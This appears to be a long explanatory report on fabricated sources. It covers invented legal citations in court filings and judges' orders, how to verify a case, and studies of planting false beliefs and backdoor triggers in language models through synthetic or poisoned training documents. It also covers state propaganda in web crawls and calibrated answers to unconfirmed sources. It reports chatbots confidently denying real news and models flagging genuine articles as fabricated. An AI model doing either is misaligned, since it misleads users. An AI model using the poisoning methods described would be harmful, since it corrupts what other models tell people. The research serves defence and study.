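Charlotin's quarterly case counts have started to fall, from 462 in the first quarter of 2026 to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 in the first eight weeks of the fourth. Charlotin largely credits better models and tools for the fall, but it may be smaller than it looks. The database grew by 879 cases between May and November, and the quarterly figures account for only about 700 of them. The rest are presumably older decisions that Charlotin found late, so the counts for recent quarters may grow too.

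Charlotin told Robert that there are not "that many cases, all things considered". Nobody knows how many citations courts receive in a year, so the database can't be used to calculate a fabrication rate, but the number of fabrications it records must be tiny by comparison. A model that reads a citation in an ordinary court filing should start by assuming the citation is probably real.

### Invented cases in judges' own orders

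Finding a case cited in a judge's order is better evidence that it exists than finding it in a lawyer's brief, but judges have relied on invented cases too. *Shahid v. Esaam* (Watkins, 2025), a Georgia Court of Appeals ruling, dealt with a woman who wanted to reopen her divorce. The trial court had refused in an order that cited two nonexistent cases. Her ex-husband's lawyer had cited both in an earlier filing and appears to have drafted the order for the judge. The appeals court cancelled the order and sent the case back for a new hearing. It also fined the lawyer $2,500, because 11 of the 15 citations in the lawyer's appeal brief were either to apparently invented cases or to real ones that had nothing to do with the point.

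In July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate, a federal judge in Mississippi, temporarily blocked a state law restricting diversity programmes in schools and colleges. His order cited an invented precedent, named plaintiffs who had never joined the case, and quoted phrases that were not in the law. Wingate explained that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity on an early draft, which was put on the docket by mistake.

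Wingate replaced the order within days, but the corrected version still cited *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, 503 F.2d 422 (4th Cir. 1974). The news site Mississippi Today searched for *Cousins* that month and couldn't find it. Fifteen months after that, the Fifth Circuit vacated a later injunction in the same lawsuit and assigned another judge. *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties* (Robinson, 2026) lists the majority's reasons, including the nonexistent case, the other fabrications and misreadings of Supreme Court precedent.

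A lookup that confirms only a case's name and citation would miss a false quotation in a court order, because the case itself may be real. Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey withdrew a decision containing nonexistent quotations that came from an intern's research with ChatGPT, according to Bloomberg Law's *Judges Admit to Using AI After Made-Up Rulings Called Out* (2025).

Wingate now requires staff to print every case they cite and attach it to the final draft, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*. Staff can't print a case that doesn't exist, so this should prevent another citation like *Cousins*, but someone still has to read the printout to catch a false quotation.

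### What a search for the name returns

Invented cases also enter genuine documents when judges condemn them. Castel discussed the fake cases by name and attached the whole *Varghese* text to his opinion, with a watermark warning against citing it. According to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), Westlaw and Lexis both included that text at first and added links from its citations to other fake cases. Within a few days, both had replaced the text with an image and added disclaimers.

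Even the lawyers defending Schwartz and his firm listed three of the fake cases in the table of authorities in the first version of their brief, though they quickly corrected it.

A model that searches for "Varghese v. China Southern Airlines" today will find many results, which should include Castel's opinion, a 2026 Fifth Circuit opinion disciplining another lawyer, and a great deal of commentary. They may also include *Varghese v. China Shenghuo Pharmaceutical Holdings*, an unrelated real case from 2008. If the model only counts matches, it may conclude that the China Southern case exists because two federal court opinions mention it, but reading those opinions would give it very strong authority that the case is fake.

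A model that sees only a passage from the appendix to Castel's opinion could mistake it for part of a real decision. Commercial databases now put a warning at the top of opinions that discuss suspect citations. By June 2026, Lexis had marked 889 opinions this way and Westlaw 797. A copy from a court's website doesn't have this warning, and a passage from the middle of an opinion may not include it.

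In mid-2025, a search for *Cousins* could have been even more misleading, because it could have returned a federal judge's order that cited the case as good authority.

A model can also make the opposite mistake and treat every case named in a sanctions opinion as fake. Castel's opinion names many real cases, including Supreme Court decisions. Some are the decisions actually found at the cited pages, and others are real precedents that ChatGPT misdescribed.

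### Tests of legal answers

Early chatbots were very unreliable on case law. In a study reported in 2024, a Stanford team, Dahl and colleagues, put more than 200,000 legal questions to ChatGPT 3.5, PaLM 2 and Llama 2. According to a law review article that Watkins quotes, the models hallucinated at least 75% of the time when asked about a court's core ruling. Watkins remarks that the share of bogus citations in the ex-husband's brief, 73%, fits the use of such a model. But the two figures measure different things, because a model can misstate the ruling in a real case.

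Commercial research tools that retrieve real documents did better but still made mistakes. UNC Law Library cites a 2025 article by Magesh and colleagues that found hallucination rates of 17% to 33% in such tools. All these figures are out of date, since the models behind them are several generations old.

In 2026 the errors seem to have become subtler. Harvey, a company that sells AI tools to lawyers, tested AI-written briefs against real court records. Hicks reports that even the strongest models sometimes conceded points the client didn't need to give up, dropped strong arguments from earlier filings, or relied on decisions a court had since set aside. The cases in such briefs are real, so checking that they exist would not catch these mistakes. Hicks gives no error rates, so it is hard to say how common they are.

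### Checking one case

Suppose a user writes that an airline's bankruptcy pauses the time limit for suing it, and cites *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 F.3d 1237 (11th Cir. 2008). ChatGPT included this citation in the *Varghese* opinion it invented, and Judge Castel recorded what actually appears at that volume and page.

The model starts with the reporter and page. Page 1237 of volume 516 falls within *Miccosukee Tribe v. United States*, a 2008 Eleventh Circuit decision that begins on page 1235. The court and year match the user's citation, so a program that checked only for a real decision with the right court and year would have accepted the citation. Westlaw and Lexis have made a similar mistake, occasionally linking a fake case to the real one at the same citation.

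Next, the model compares the parties, and neither name matches. The citation is wrong, but people mistype citations to real cases, so the model should also search for the case name. It finds a Supreme Court decision called *Zicherman v. Korean Air Lines Co.*, 516 U.S. 217 (1996). The volume number is the same, but the reporter, page, court and year are all different, so a typing error seems unlikely.

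The model then reads the *holding*, the court's ruling on the legal question. The Supreme Court held that the Warsaw Convention, an older treaty on air travel, did not let a plaintiff recover damages for the loss of a relative's companionship. The decision doesn't cover whether bankruptcy pauses a time limit, so it doesn't support the claim even if it is the case the user meant.

If the holding had supported the claim, the model would still need to confirm that the case was good law. A *citator*, such as Shepard's on Lexis or KeyCite on Westlaw, lists what later courts have done with a decision. Somebody has to read the result, because a court can overrule one part of a decision and leave the rest standing. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, Watkins relied on a 1991 case involving Franco's Pizza & Delicatessen for the rule that a certain Georgia statute doesn't let courts award lawyers' fees for an appeal.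 A later court had overruled that case on other grounds, so a model that discarded every case marked "overruled" would have lost a decision that was still good authority on fees.

### What each result lets a model say

| What the check finds | What the model can say |
|---|---|
| A different case at the cited page, and no case of that name in a nearly complete database | The case does not appear to exist, and the page belongs to a different case, which the model should name |
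| A different case at the cited page, but a real case of that name elsewhere | The citation is wrong, and the user may have meant the other case |
| A real case whose holding doesn't support the point | The case exists but doesn't support the point |
| A real case that a later court overruled on this point | The case once supported the point but is no longer good law on it |
| A real case that supports the point, with nothing against it in a citator | The case supports the point and appeared to be good law on the date of the check |
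| Nothing, for an unreported, foreign, very recent or sealed decision | The model couldn't confirm the case, but its search could easily have missed a real one |

A model should claim no more than its search supports. After one failed search for *Cousins*, Mississippi Today reported that either the case didn't exist or the citation was wrong. The legal blog The Volokh Conspiracy (2025) went a little further, saying that no case seemed to exist under that name or at that citation. Arrington (2026), in *Federal appeals court takes state DEI case away from Judge Henry Wingate*, could say flatly that there was no such case, because an appeals court had ruled on it by then. If the point matters, the model can also suggest asking the court's clerk, who settled whether *Varghese* existed.

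Failing to find a case does not show that the legal rule it was cited for is wrong. In *Shahid v. Esaam*, the ex-husband's lawyer asked for fees and cited *Johnson v. Johnson*, 285 Ga. 408 (2009). The judges couldn't find the case by name, citation or supposed holding, but they rejected the argument because more than 30 years of real Georgia decisions contradicted it. A model that comes across an invented case should likewise look for real decisions on the question before it tells the user what the law is.

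Without a search tool, a model can't give any of the answers in the table. It can point out flaws in the text, such as a decision that cites itself, and tell the user which volume and page to look up. It shouldn't assure the user that the case is on Westlaw.

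## What do models learn from fabricated documents in their training data?

A model can learn a fabricated claim as fact from its training documents, even if those documents also label the claim as false. Models can also learn to trust some sources more than others, but researchers have shown this mainly in small, artificial experiments.

Most of the evidence comes from fine-tuning a finished model on a fairly small set of documents. Few researchers can afford to repeat *pretraining*, the first and by far the largest stage of training. A result from fine-tuning may not hold for pretraining.

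### Learning the claim but not the warning

Suppose a document warns that the article below it is false, and the article gives the temperature for baking cakes as 450°F instead of the usual 350°F. Training makes each word of the document more likely, including "450". The model could learn that the figure appears in articles marked as false, or it could learn to make "450" more likely whenever the subject is baking cakes. Either lesson helps it predict the training documents, but the second will lead it to give users the wrong temperature.

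*Negation Neglect* (2026) found that models mostly learn to believe fabricated claims even when the training documents say they are false. After fine-tuning on documents that repeatedly flagged a claim as false, a model's average rate of belief rose from 2.5% to 88.6%. Without the warnings, it rose only slightly more, to 92.4%. Yet the same model judged the claims false when it read the documents in its context.

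Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had already seen a similar effect. For each false claim, they had a language model write 40,000 documents that treated it as true, including mock academic papers, news articles and textbooks. They mixed these with 40,000 ordinary web pages and fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B on the result. Then they repeated the training with various warnings:

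| What the researchers added | Effect on belief in the claim |
|---|---|
| A sentence saying that the document was synthetic and meant to make models believe something false | Lower only for blatantly false claims |
| The same sentence, plus a list of the false parts | Lower only for blatantly false claims |
| A label calling it "a fake document from Makebelievistan" | Lower only for blatantly false claims |
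| An instruction to pretend that the claim was true, in training chats | The model did not come to believe the claim |

One blatantly false claim was that gravity follows an inverse cube law. When the researchers asked models whether the documents were trustworthy, the models easily spotted the warnings. Either the models did not use this ability during training, or they used it and absorbed the claims anyway.

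The last row is different because the model had a reason to treat the claim as part of a role. Slocum and colleagues suggest that training then changed how the model plays a role but not its ordinary answers. The same instruction was less effective at the top of a document than in a chat.

These results suggest that retraction notices may do little to stop a model from learning a retracted finding. Publishers usually leave the paper online with a notice attached, so a model could train on both. This is an inference, because Slocum and colleagues trained models on thousands of synthetic documents about one claim, whereas a retracted paper is one document and other papers may contradict it. The same reasoning applies to the bixonimania preprints, which contained statements that they were made up.

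A correction that states the truth should help more than a warning alone, since it gives the model the right words to predict. *Just as Humans Need Vaccines, So Do Models* (2025) proposes making false claims 5% to 10% of the fine-tuning data, each marked as false and paired with a correction. If models tend to ignore the marks, most of the benefit will have to come from the corrections.

### How firmly a model holds a planted claim

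A model might repeat a planted claim without relying on it for anything else. Slocum and colleagues therefore tested 24 false claims in several ways. For the cake claim, they asked the model to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules for a commercial bakery and estimate a bakery's maintenance budget. Unless a claim was blatantly false, the model consistently used it, even when the question didn't mention it.

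The fine-tuned model also defended the claims. When the researchers told it that it had just been fine-tuned on something false and should answer from first principles, its belief fell only slightly. In four-turn debates, Claude 4 Sonnet pointed out contradictions, but the fine-tuned model usually kept its position and often cited details from the fabricated documents in response. A model that had received the same claim in a prompt was much more likely to concede.

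Extra reasoning did not help either. Qwen3-32B rarely changed its answer partway through its reasoning, even when the researchers told it to look for contradictions. In one case, its reasoning mentioned that 350°F was common advice for cakes, but it still chose 450°F. Slocum and colleagues think current training may not reward models for questioning what they firmly believe, so a model with different training might do better.

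Training instilled blatantly false claims less firmly. The model trained on the inverse cube law used it to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when asked to criticise a text containing it.

The researchers also planted 20 false claims and 20 true ones in a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and looked for differences in how the model represented them internally. Their probes could tell most of the false claims from true statements but failed on the most plausible ones, which included every false claim about events after the model's training cutoff. Even a successful probe doesn't show that the model disbelieves a claim, because the probe could be detecting quirks of the synthetic documents, such as unusually frequent words for surprise.

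Belief typically appeared after 2,000 to 10,000 documents, and less plausible claims needed more. The probability the model assigned to a claim before training accounted for about 60% of the variation on most of the tests. This is partly consistent with Bayes' rule, since a claim with a low prior should need stronger evidence. But the documents about each claim all came from one description the researchers wrote, so, like copied reports, thousands of them should have counted for little more than one.

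Planted claims sometimes affect decisions less strongly. In *Misinformation Without Triggers*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) trained eight models on false documents and compared them with models trained on matching truthful ones. The models trained on false documents gave the false answer to direct questions 95.8% to 100% of the time. In a card game that depended on the same facts, they made the choice matching the false answer only 1.7 to 14.4 percentage points more often than the comparison models. Some false documents also influenced decisions even when the model answered the direct question correctly. Direct questions are therefore a poor test of how much harm a fabricated document has done.

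### When false statements compete with true ones

In real training data, a false claim often competes with true statements on the same subject. In *Layer of Truth*, Churina, Chebrolu and Jaidka (2026) varied the balance of true and false texts while continuing the pretraining of four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5 to 7 billion weights. The texts covered 52 simple facts. Some gave the right answer (hockey players hit a puck), and others gave a plausible wrong one (they hit a ball). The texts imitated encyclopedias, news stories, forums, social media and academic papers.

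| Share of texts with the wrong answer | How often models gave the wrong answer |
|---|---|
| 10% | 5% to 9% |
| 50% | 27% to 33% |
| 90% or 100% | More than 55%, and about 64% for the largest model |

According to the paper's abstract, poisoning rates of 50% to 100% flipped over 55% of answers, but the detailed results show a much smaller effect at 50%, when true and false texts were equally common. At that rate, the models gave the wrong answer at most a third of the time, perhaps because they had already learned the right one.

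As the share of false texts rose, wrong answers replaced right ones, while unclear answers stayed at around 25% to 35%. The models did not become noticeably more hesitant, so a user would have had little warning that a model's knowledge had changed.

The changes also tended to be sudden. With only false texts, a visible shift appeared after about 1,000 training steps of four short texts each, or roughly 77 texts per fact. That is far fewer than the thousands of documents in Slocum and colleagues' experiments, but the models here were smaller, the claims simpler and the tests different, so neither number is a general threshold.

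The shifts were larger for concrete, familiar facts than for specialised ones. Slocum and colleagues, however, found that claims contradicting basic knowledge were harder to plant. The results may differ because "ball" is a believable answer to a familiar question, whereas an inverse cube law of gravity conflicts with much of physics.

Some of the change may also have been general damage to the models. Late in training, their justifications for wrong answers broke down into repetitive loops, and their scores on a test of commonsense reasoning fell sharply. Continued training without false texts caused a much smaller fall.

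The percentages in the table are shares of a tiny collection that contained only texts about the chosen facts, so they don't mean that 10% of a web crawl would have to be false before a model began to make mistakes. The number of documents that discuss a particular fact, and how many of those are wrong, probably matter more. For an obscure subject, a few fabricated documents could outnumber the accurate ones.

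### Can a model learn which sources to trust?

*The SMeL Test* points out that pretraining text usually comes without information about its source, so a model must judge reliability mainly by superficial features of style. But a model could in principle also learn from whether a source's statements agree with other documents.

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) tested this by giving 4,000 famous people meaningless code names. They fine-tuned a 2.8-billion-parameter model in two stages.

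In the first stage, the model was trained on definitions of code names, such as a statement that "xyz" is Cleopatra, and on separate questions and answers about those names. Each definition began with one of two tags, which stood for a reliable and an unreliable source. When a definition had the reliable tag, the answers always matched it, so a question about what xyz did had the answer "queen". The answers never matched a definition with the unreliable tag, so if "abc" was defined as Socrates, they described somebody else. The tags were random strings of letters, so the model could learn what they meant only from this pattern.

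In the second stage, the model saw definitions of new code names, each marked with one of the same two tags, but no questions or answers. The researchers then asked about the new names. The model answered better when the definition had the reliable tag, even though nothing in the second stage showed which definitions were right.

The researchers call this *implicit meta-learning*. Meta-learning means learning how to learn, and here it was implicit because it came from ordinary training not designed to produce it. They describe the differences, measured over 20 repetitions, as "small but significant". The gap was wider when they asked directly for the name behind a code. The gap first became noticeable in models with a billion weights and was larger in bigger models.

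The model does not seem to have stored which tag went with which name. After the first stage, a probe could not recover the tag from the model's activations when the model answered a question. So the tag probably affected how well the model learned a definition, and the model did not keep it as a label to use later. A model could therefore learn more from good sources and still be unable to identify where a fact came from.

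This kind of learning can also mislead the model. In another version, definitions with the reliable tag were true for only 95% of the names, and definitions with the unreliable tag were false for 95%. The model absorbed false definitions with the reliable tag more than true ones with the unreliable tag. A source that is usually right would therefore gain extra influence when it is wrong.

The researchers also could not explain why the model did better with a completely new tag than with the reliable one when they asked it directly for names. It might have learned to discount the bad source more than to favour the good one. But when the researchers combined both stages, the reliable tag did better than the new one.

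In another test, the researchers replaced the random tags with "is" and "isn't" and skipped the first stage. The model learned the "is" statements better than the "isn't" statements when asked for names, but not when asked about facts such as a person's country. A denial inside the sentence may therefore sometimes work where a separate warning fails, but the evidence from this small experiment is mixed.

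Later evidence is also mixed. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a 2023 experiment by Berglund and colleagues as another case in which models learned more from reliable sources. Slocum and colleagues looked for a similar effect in more realistic documents by rewriting their synthetic texts to mention famous people and institutions, invented ones, or none at all. These changes made no difference to belief. Replacing technical language with everyday language reduced belief on some tests, but it also made the documents more generic.

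These findings don't necessarily conflict. Krasheninnikov and colleagues gave the model many examples in which a tag predicted whether a statement was right. Slocum and colleagues relied on what the model had already learned about famous institutions, and they used so many documents that a small credibility effect could have been hard to see. The experiments suggest that a model can learn to trust a source from a clear enough pattern, but that a respected university's name may not provide one.

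Style may matter more than names when documents disagree. *Formality is Favored* (2024) trained models on conflicting details written in ten styles. The models tended to prefer the versions in formal styles, such as those of textbooks, newspapers, scientific reports and Wikipedia articles. This preference is reasonable if formal writing is usually more accurate, but fabricated papers are also formal.

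### Propaganda in web archives

Governments and propagandists already publish enough material for some of it to reach training data. The Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab), part of the Atlantic Council, a US think tank, looked for such material in Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers use for training. DFRLab's *Pravda in the pipeline* (April 2026) also tested whether the base version of Llama 3.1 405B, which has had no training as a chatbot, had memorised any of it. The researchers gave the model the first sentence of an article and checked whether it produced the rest.

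| Material | What Common Crawl held | Did the model reproduce it? |
|---|---|---|
| An article by the Russian state outlet RT about supposed US biolabs in Ukraine | At least 17 copies from 2023 | Yes, almost word for word |
| Reliable Russian News, a site in Russia's Doppelgänger campaign | Nearly 10,000 pages | No |
| Articles from Glassbridge, a network of Chinese public relations firms | Pages without any article text, in every case checked | No |
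| Press releases on Glassbridge sites | Readable text | Yes, in some cases |
| The English site of the pro-Russian Pravda network | About 40,000 pages by November 2025, up from 37 a year earlier | Not tested, because most were newer than the model |

Glassbridge failed because its sites loaded their articles with JavaScript, a programming language that runs in the reader's browser. Common Crawl's software doesn't run JavaScript, so the archive saved empty pages. The press releases on the same sites didn't need JavaScript, and the model could complete one about a Chinese documentary on the Iraq War almost exactly.

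Doppelgänger's pages did reach the archive, but the model reproduced none of the text that DFRLab tried. Meta may have filtered the pages out before training, or the model may have trained on them without memorising them, since models don't memorise all of their training data. The RT article appeared at least 17 times, which made it more likely to be memorised.

DFRLab concludes that propaganda has "already" compromised training data. The RT result is good evidence that the article was in Llama's data, but a model can memorise an article without treating its claims as true. A base model is trained to continue text, so when it is given the opening of an RT article, the right continuation is the rest of that article. Testing whether the model had adopted the claim would require asking it about biolabs in other ways and comparing its answers with those of a model trained without the article.

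The Pravda network is a greater concern for newer models. According to *TildeOpen LLM* (2026), investigators found that it published more than 3.6 million articles in 2024, apparently to fill training data rather than attract readers. The developers of TildeOpen, a language model for European languages, filtered Russian state propaganda out of their data and knew of no earlier model whose developers had done so.

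### State media and what models say

In *State media control influences large language models*, Waight, Yang and colleagues (2026) searched an open collection of training data for passages that matched news scripted or promoted by the Chinese state. They found matches in about 3.1 million documents, or 1.64% of the Chinese part of the collection. The share was as high as 24% among documents that mentioned particular political leaders or institutions.

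Only 12% of the matching documents came from known government or news sites. Most of the text had spread to other pages, so a developer who blocked a list of state websites would miss most of it. A model would also have trouble recognising the source, because the copies no longer carried the original outlet's name.

To test the effect on answers, the researchers continued pretraining Llama 2 13B on three sets of Chinese documents: news scripted by the state, other state-controlled news on the same topics, and ordinary web pages. All three made the model more favourable to the Chinese government, but the scripted news had the strongest effect. After 6,400 scripted articles, the model's answers in Chinese were more favourable than the original model's in almost 80% of comparisons. The original model said yes when asked whether China was an autocracy, while the model trained on scripted news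 denied it and cited the "people's democracy".

Commercial models' behaviour is consistent with this. Waight and colleagues report on their companion website that nine people, in a blinded comparison of commercial models' Chinese and English answers about Chinese politics, rated the Chinese answer more favourable 75.3% of the time. Across 37 countries, models also tended to describe governments more favourably in the languages of countries with less press freedom. Messing, one of the researchers, later tested newer models and found the same pattern and much higher rates of memorisation.

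These comparisons between languages can't show that state media caused the difference. People who write in Chinese may favour China for other reasons, and censors remove criticism while state media adds praise. The Llama 2 experiment provides causal evidence, but only for a small, old model whose original training data contained little Chinese. The study also measured how favourable the answers were, not whether models had learned fabricated facts.

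The share of state media in training data depends heavily on the language. In *The World as Viewed by 136 Countries*, Li, Haider and colleagues (2026) searched FineWeb, a large training dataset drawn from Common Crawl. In 2025, state media made up 0.19% of its English pages, 7.8% of its Belarusian pages and 17.8% of its Uyghur pages. More than half of the Belarusian and Uyghur state media pages came from outlets under state control. The rest came from editorially independent outlets, a group that also includes the BBC.

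The independent outlets are disappearing from the English data. State-controlled outlets supplied 39% of the state media pages in 2013 and 93% in 2025. Much of the recent change came from independent publishers blocking web crawlers, while controlled outlets mostly stayed available. Part of the increase reflects how the researchers classified outlets, but with labels from 2022 the share still rose from 33% to 82%. A developer who respects publishers' blocks may therefore end up with a less reliable mix of news, even if nobody has planted documents in the data.

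### Would the same thing happen in pretraining?

Slocum and colleagues trained their model on about 20 million tokens (words or pieces of words) for each false claim, and half of the training documents were about the claim. The English part of FineWeb has more than 15 trillion tokens. In that dataset, 20 million tokens would be little more than one in a million, and they would be mixed with everything else written on the subject.

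The order of training also matters. Researchers test the model right after fine-tuning, so no later training can correct a planted claim. A fabricated document in pretraining may be followed by trillions of words of other text and then by all the training that turns the model into a chatbot. During that later training, the model could forget the claim or learn a better-supported one.

However, fabricated documents may do harm even if they are a small share of the training data. DFRLab cites a 2025 study by Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute in which 250 malicious documents in the pretraining data were enough to compromise models with up to 13 billion parameters. But the attack taught the models to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, a behavior that no other document would contradict. A false claim about a war or a medicine has to compete with everything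 else in the training data about that subject.

The fine-tuning experiments used thousands of documents, while bixonimania, an invented subject, had only two preprints. Those two could still influence a model, because it may see little else on the topic. Researchers could measure the effect of the number of documents by adding different numbers of fabricated papers to a full pretraining run and testing the finished model.

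DFRLab also says that retraining from scratch is the only way to remove harmful content from a model's weights. The fine-tuning results suggest this is too pessimistic. If further training can replace a true belief with a false one, it can presumably do the reverse, though a developer first has to find out which false claim the model has learned.

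## What should a model do and say when it cannot confirm a source?

A model that can't yet confirm a source can check it, attribute the claim to whoever supplied it, answer from other evidence, ask the user for the document, or decline to rely on it. The right choice depends mostly on how much harm a mistake would do and how much effort a check would take.

Suppose a user will lose an hour if a reference is invented. If the reference came from a published paper and has a 0.2% chance of being fabricated, the expected loss is about seven seconds, so a search that takes half a minute isn't worth it. If it came from a chatbot that invents 35% of its references, the expected loss is 21 minutes, and the search is clearly worth it. In a court filing, where invented cases have cost lawyers $5,000, even a 0.2% risk means an expected loss of about $10, which is more than most lookups cost.

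Attributing the claim to its source takes almost no effort, and it is enough when the user wants the claim reported, as in a summary of a meeting. If the user asks whether the claim is true, the model also needs other evidence, which is easy to find on a well-studied subject. Asking the user for the document makes sense if they probably have it, as with a company's internal report, but not if they saw a figure on social media.

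Declining to rely on a source is best when a mistake could do serious harm and nothing else supports the claim, for example when the only basis for a drug dose is a study the model can't find. The model can still answer the question using what it knows.

### A study and a statistic

Suppose a user says a new study by Okafor and Lind found that a 20-minute walk after dinner halves the rise in blood sugar, and asks whether to start walking. The study is made up for this example, but the model has no search tool and doesn't know that.

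| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overtrusting | Yes. Okafor and Lind showed that a walk after dinner halves the rise in blood sugar, so it's one of the best things you can do. |
| Calibrated | I don't know this study, but it may be too recent or too little cited for me to recognise. Other research does show that walking after a meal lowers the rise in blood sugar, though a reduction of half sounds large. A short walk is a good idea for most people either way. If you want to quote the figure, paste in the abstract and I'll check what it says. |
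| Oversceptical | This study does not appear to exist, and the figure is probably fabricated. I'd advise you to ignore it. |

The calibrated answer doesn't depend on whether the study exists, because the advice rests on other research. If the user took insulin and wanted to lower the dose because of the study, the model should say plainly that an unconfirmed study doesn't justify lowering the dose and that the user should talk to a doctor before changing it.

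People outside an organisation can't check some of its statistics. Suppose a manager asks for a slide saying that, according to the company's own survey, 43% of customers would pay more for faster delivery.

| Version | Answer |
|---|---|
| Overtrusting | 43% of our customers will pay more for faster delivery, so we should raise the price. |
| Calibrated | In our customer survey, 43% said they would pay more for faster delivery. (Before you set a price, check how many people answered and whether the question named an amount. People often say they would pay more than they actually do.) |
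| Oversceptical | I can't verify this statistic, so I've left it off the slide. |

The manager is in a much better position than the model to know whether the survey took place. The model can be more useful by pointing out what the survey can't show.

### "I have no record of this" and "this did not happen"

An overly sceptical answer can mislead a user as badly as an invented reference. US forces captured Nicolás Maduro on 3 January 2026, as The Boston Globe's *Trump Venezuela updates* (2026) reported. When *Wired* asked ChatGPT about the capture that day, it denied that it had happened and suggested that the user might be confused because of "sensational headlines" and "social media misinformation" (Marcus, *Why ChatGPT can’t be trusted with breaking news*).

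Marcus blames the training cutoff and argues that language models on their own are always stuck in the past, while CJR blames ChatGPT's failure to search. CJR better explains why the answer stayed wrong, because Marcus found that it had improved within a couple of hours, and nobody retrains a large model that quickly.

But neither the cutoff nor the missing search explains ChatGPT's certainty. The capture came after the cutoff, so the lack of a record wasn't evidence either way. Even without searching, ChatGPT could have said, "My training data ends in September 2024, so I wouldn't know about this. A news site will have the latest."

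Claude came close to this. According to *Wired*'s article, *The US Invaded Venezuela and Captured Nicolás Maduro. ChatGPT Disagrees*, Claude first replied that it had no information about a capture and that this "hasn't happened as of my knowledge cutoff in January 2025". The quoted statement was literally true because the raid came a year later. Claude then searched, listed ten news sources and summarised the morning's events.

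Perplexity also gave a date, saying that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", but it still blamed misinformation. CJR warns that confident errors like this can persuade people that somebody has manipulated them. A Perplexity spokesman told *Wired* that the question had been flagged as "likely fraud", which led the system to use less computing power on it. The system should have used more, because a surprising claim about a recent event needs more checking.

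A model may not know exactly where its knowledge ends. *LLMLagBench* (2025), which tests models on dated events, found that a single model can have several partial cutoffs. The cutoffs stated by developers and models sometimes differed from the measured ones by months or even years. A model should therefore also be careful about events just before its official cutoff. For events after the cutoff, *Diagnosing LLM Arbitration Behavior over Pre-evidence Epistemic States in RAG-based Fact-Checking* (2026) does not count sticking to a prior belief as reliable fact-checking, because the model's knowledge of those events is either outdated or missing.

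Newer models still confuse unfamiliar news with false news. Zhang and Stadie (2026), in *One Fabrication Is Enough*, showed four models single passages of news from after their cutoffs, told them the date, and asked whether each passage was fabricated. The models flagged 98% of the passages from invented articles, but also 46% of the genuine ones:

| Model | Invented passages flagged | Genuine passages flagged |
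|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 92% | 20% |
| GPT-5.6 | 100% | 42% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 100% | 53% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 100% | 68% |

If one news passage in a hundred were invented, about 98% of the passages flagged at the average rates would be real. Yet the models could tell real passages from fabricated ones to some extent. When Zhang and Stadie told them that exactly one of five passages was fabricated, they picked the right one 94% of the time. The main problem was that the models called passages fabricated on too little suspicion.

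Search makes chatbots much more accurate about recent events. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested six chatbots on 2,100 multiple-choice questions about same-day BBC stories over two weeks in February 2026. The best four scored above 90%. In a comparison, accuracy was 51% to 61% without search and 89% to 97% with it.

However, a model can't believe everything a user says about the news. When Suzgun and colleagues slightly altered a fact in the question, as a user who misremembered it might, accuracy fell to between 19% and 70%. The most vulnerable model accepted the false detail 64% of the time. A model that searches should check the question's premise as well as look for the answer.

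### What a check can establish

The easiest check is to open the link or DOI. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* gave three models a program that tests links, and let them correct their answers using the results. If a page is missing, the program looks for an old copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of the web. The share of dead links fell from 16.0% to 0.6% for GPT-5.1, from 6.1% to 0.1% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and from 4.9% to 0.8% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The improvement may be slightly smaller, because the paper also reports that 1.8% of GPT-5.1's final links probably never existed, which is more than the 0.6% it reports as dead in total.

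The tool helped only if the model acted on the results. A smaller model, GPT-5 nano, ran it but kept proposing links that the tool had already flagged.

A link that fails to open is weak evidence of fabrication. The program couldn't classify 10% to 20% of links, often because of paywalls or sites that block automated visitors. When the researchers tried 600 of these in a real browser, 89% were live or accessible. Even among dead links from OpenAI's deep research agent, which writes long reports from web searches, about 65% had once worked.

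Even a link that opens can lead to the wrong work. In *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models*, one model paired the exact title of a real cardiovascular study with the PubMed number of an orthodontics paper. After opening a link, a model should therefore compare the cited title and authors with those in the record.

Badalova and Mayr tested five tools that do this on 104 references, of which 33 had a problem and 71 were sound:

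| Tool | Problem references missed (of 33) | Sound references wrongly flagged (of 71) |
|---|---|---|
| RefChecker | 1 | 36 |
| CheckIfExist | 2 | 34 |
| Hallucinator | 4 | 28 |
| HalRef | 9 | 53 |
| HalluCiteChecker | 15 | 20 |

A pass from the best of these tools, RefChecker, is much stronger evidence than a flag. It passed 49% of the sound references and only 3% of the problem references, so a pass multiplies the odds that a reference is sound by about 16. A flag only about doubles the odds that a reference has a problem. HalRef's flags were worthless in this test, because it flagged 73% of the problem references and 75% of the sound ones. This may be because it was built for papers in one conference's format.

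The test was small, and 26 of the 33 problem references came from one document. Many of the problems were wrong details rather than invented works, so these figures don't directly measure how well the tools catch fabrications.

None of these steps shows that a source supports the claim, so the model also has to read the relevant passage, such as the holding of a court case. Suzgun and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Wu and colleagues suggesting that 30% to 50% of the individual statements in chatbots' medical answers may lack adequate support from their sources. Reading seems to be easier for models than finding the right page. In the news test, retrieval failures caused over 70% of errors, and models that found the right article almost always answered correctly.

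A model should also tell the user what it was able to check. "I found this paper in PubMed but could only read the abstract" is more useful than "verified" because the user then knows what is left to check.

### Searching the same web again

A second search helps little if it returns the same bad pages. In *False Belief Dissemination, Persistence and Mitigation in Multi-Agent Social Networks*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) built a simulated web and let groups of six AI agents discuss claims about things that don't exist. In each group, one agent promoted the claim and published articles supporting it. The other five could search, exchange messages and take notes, and they published their own articles whenever they accepted the claim.

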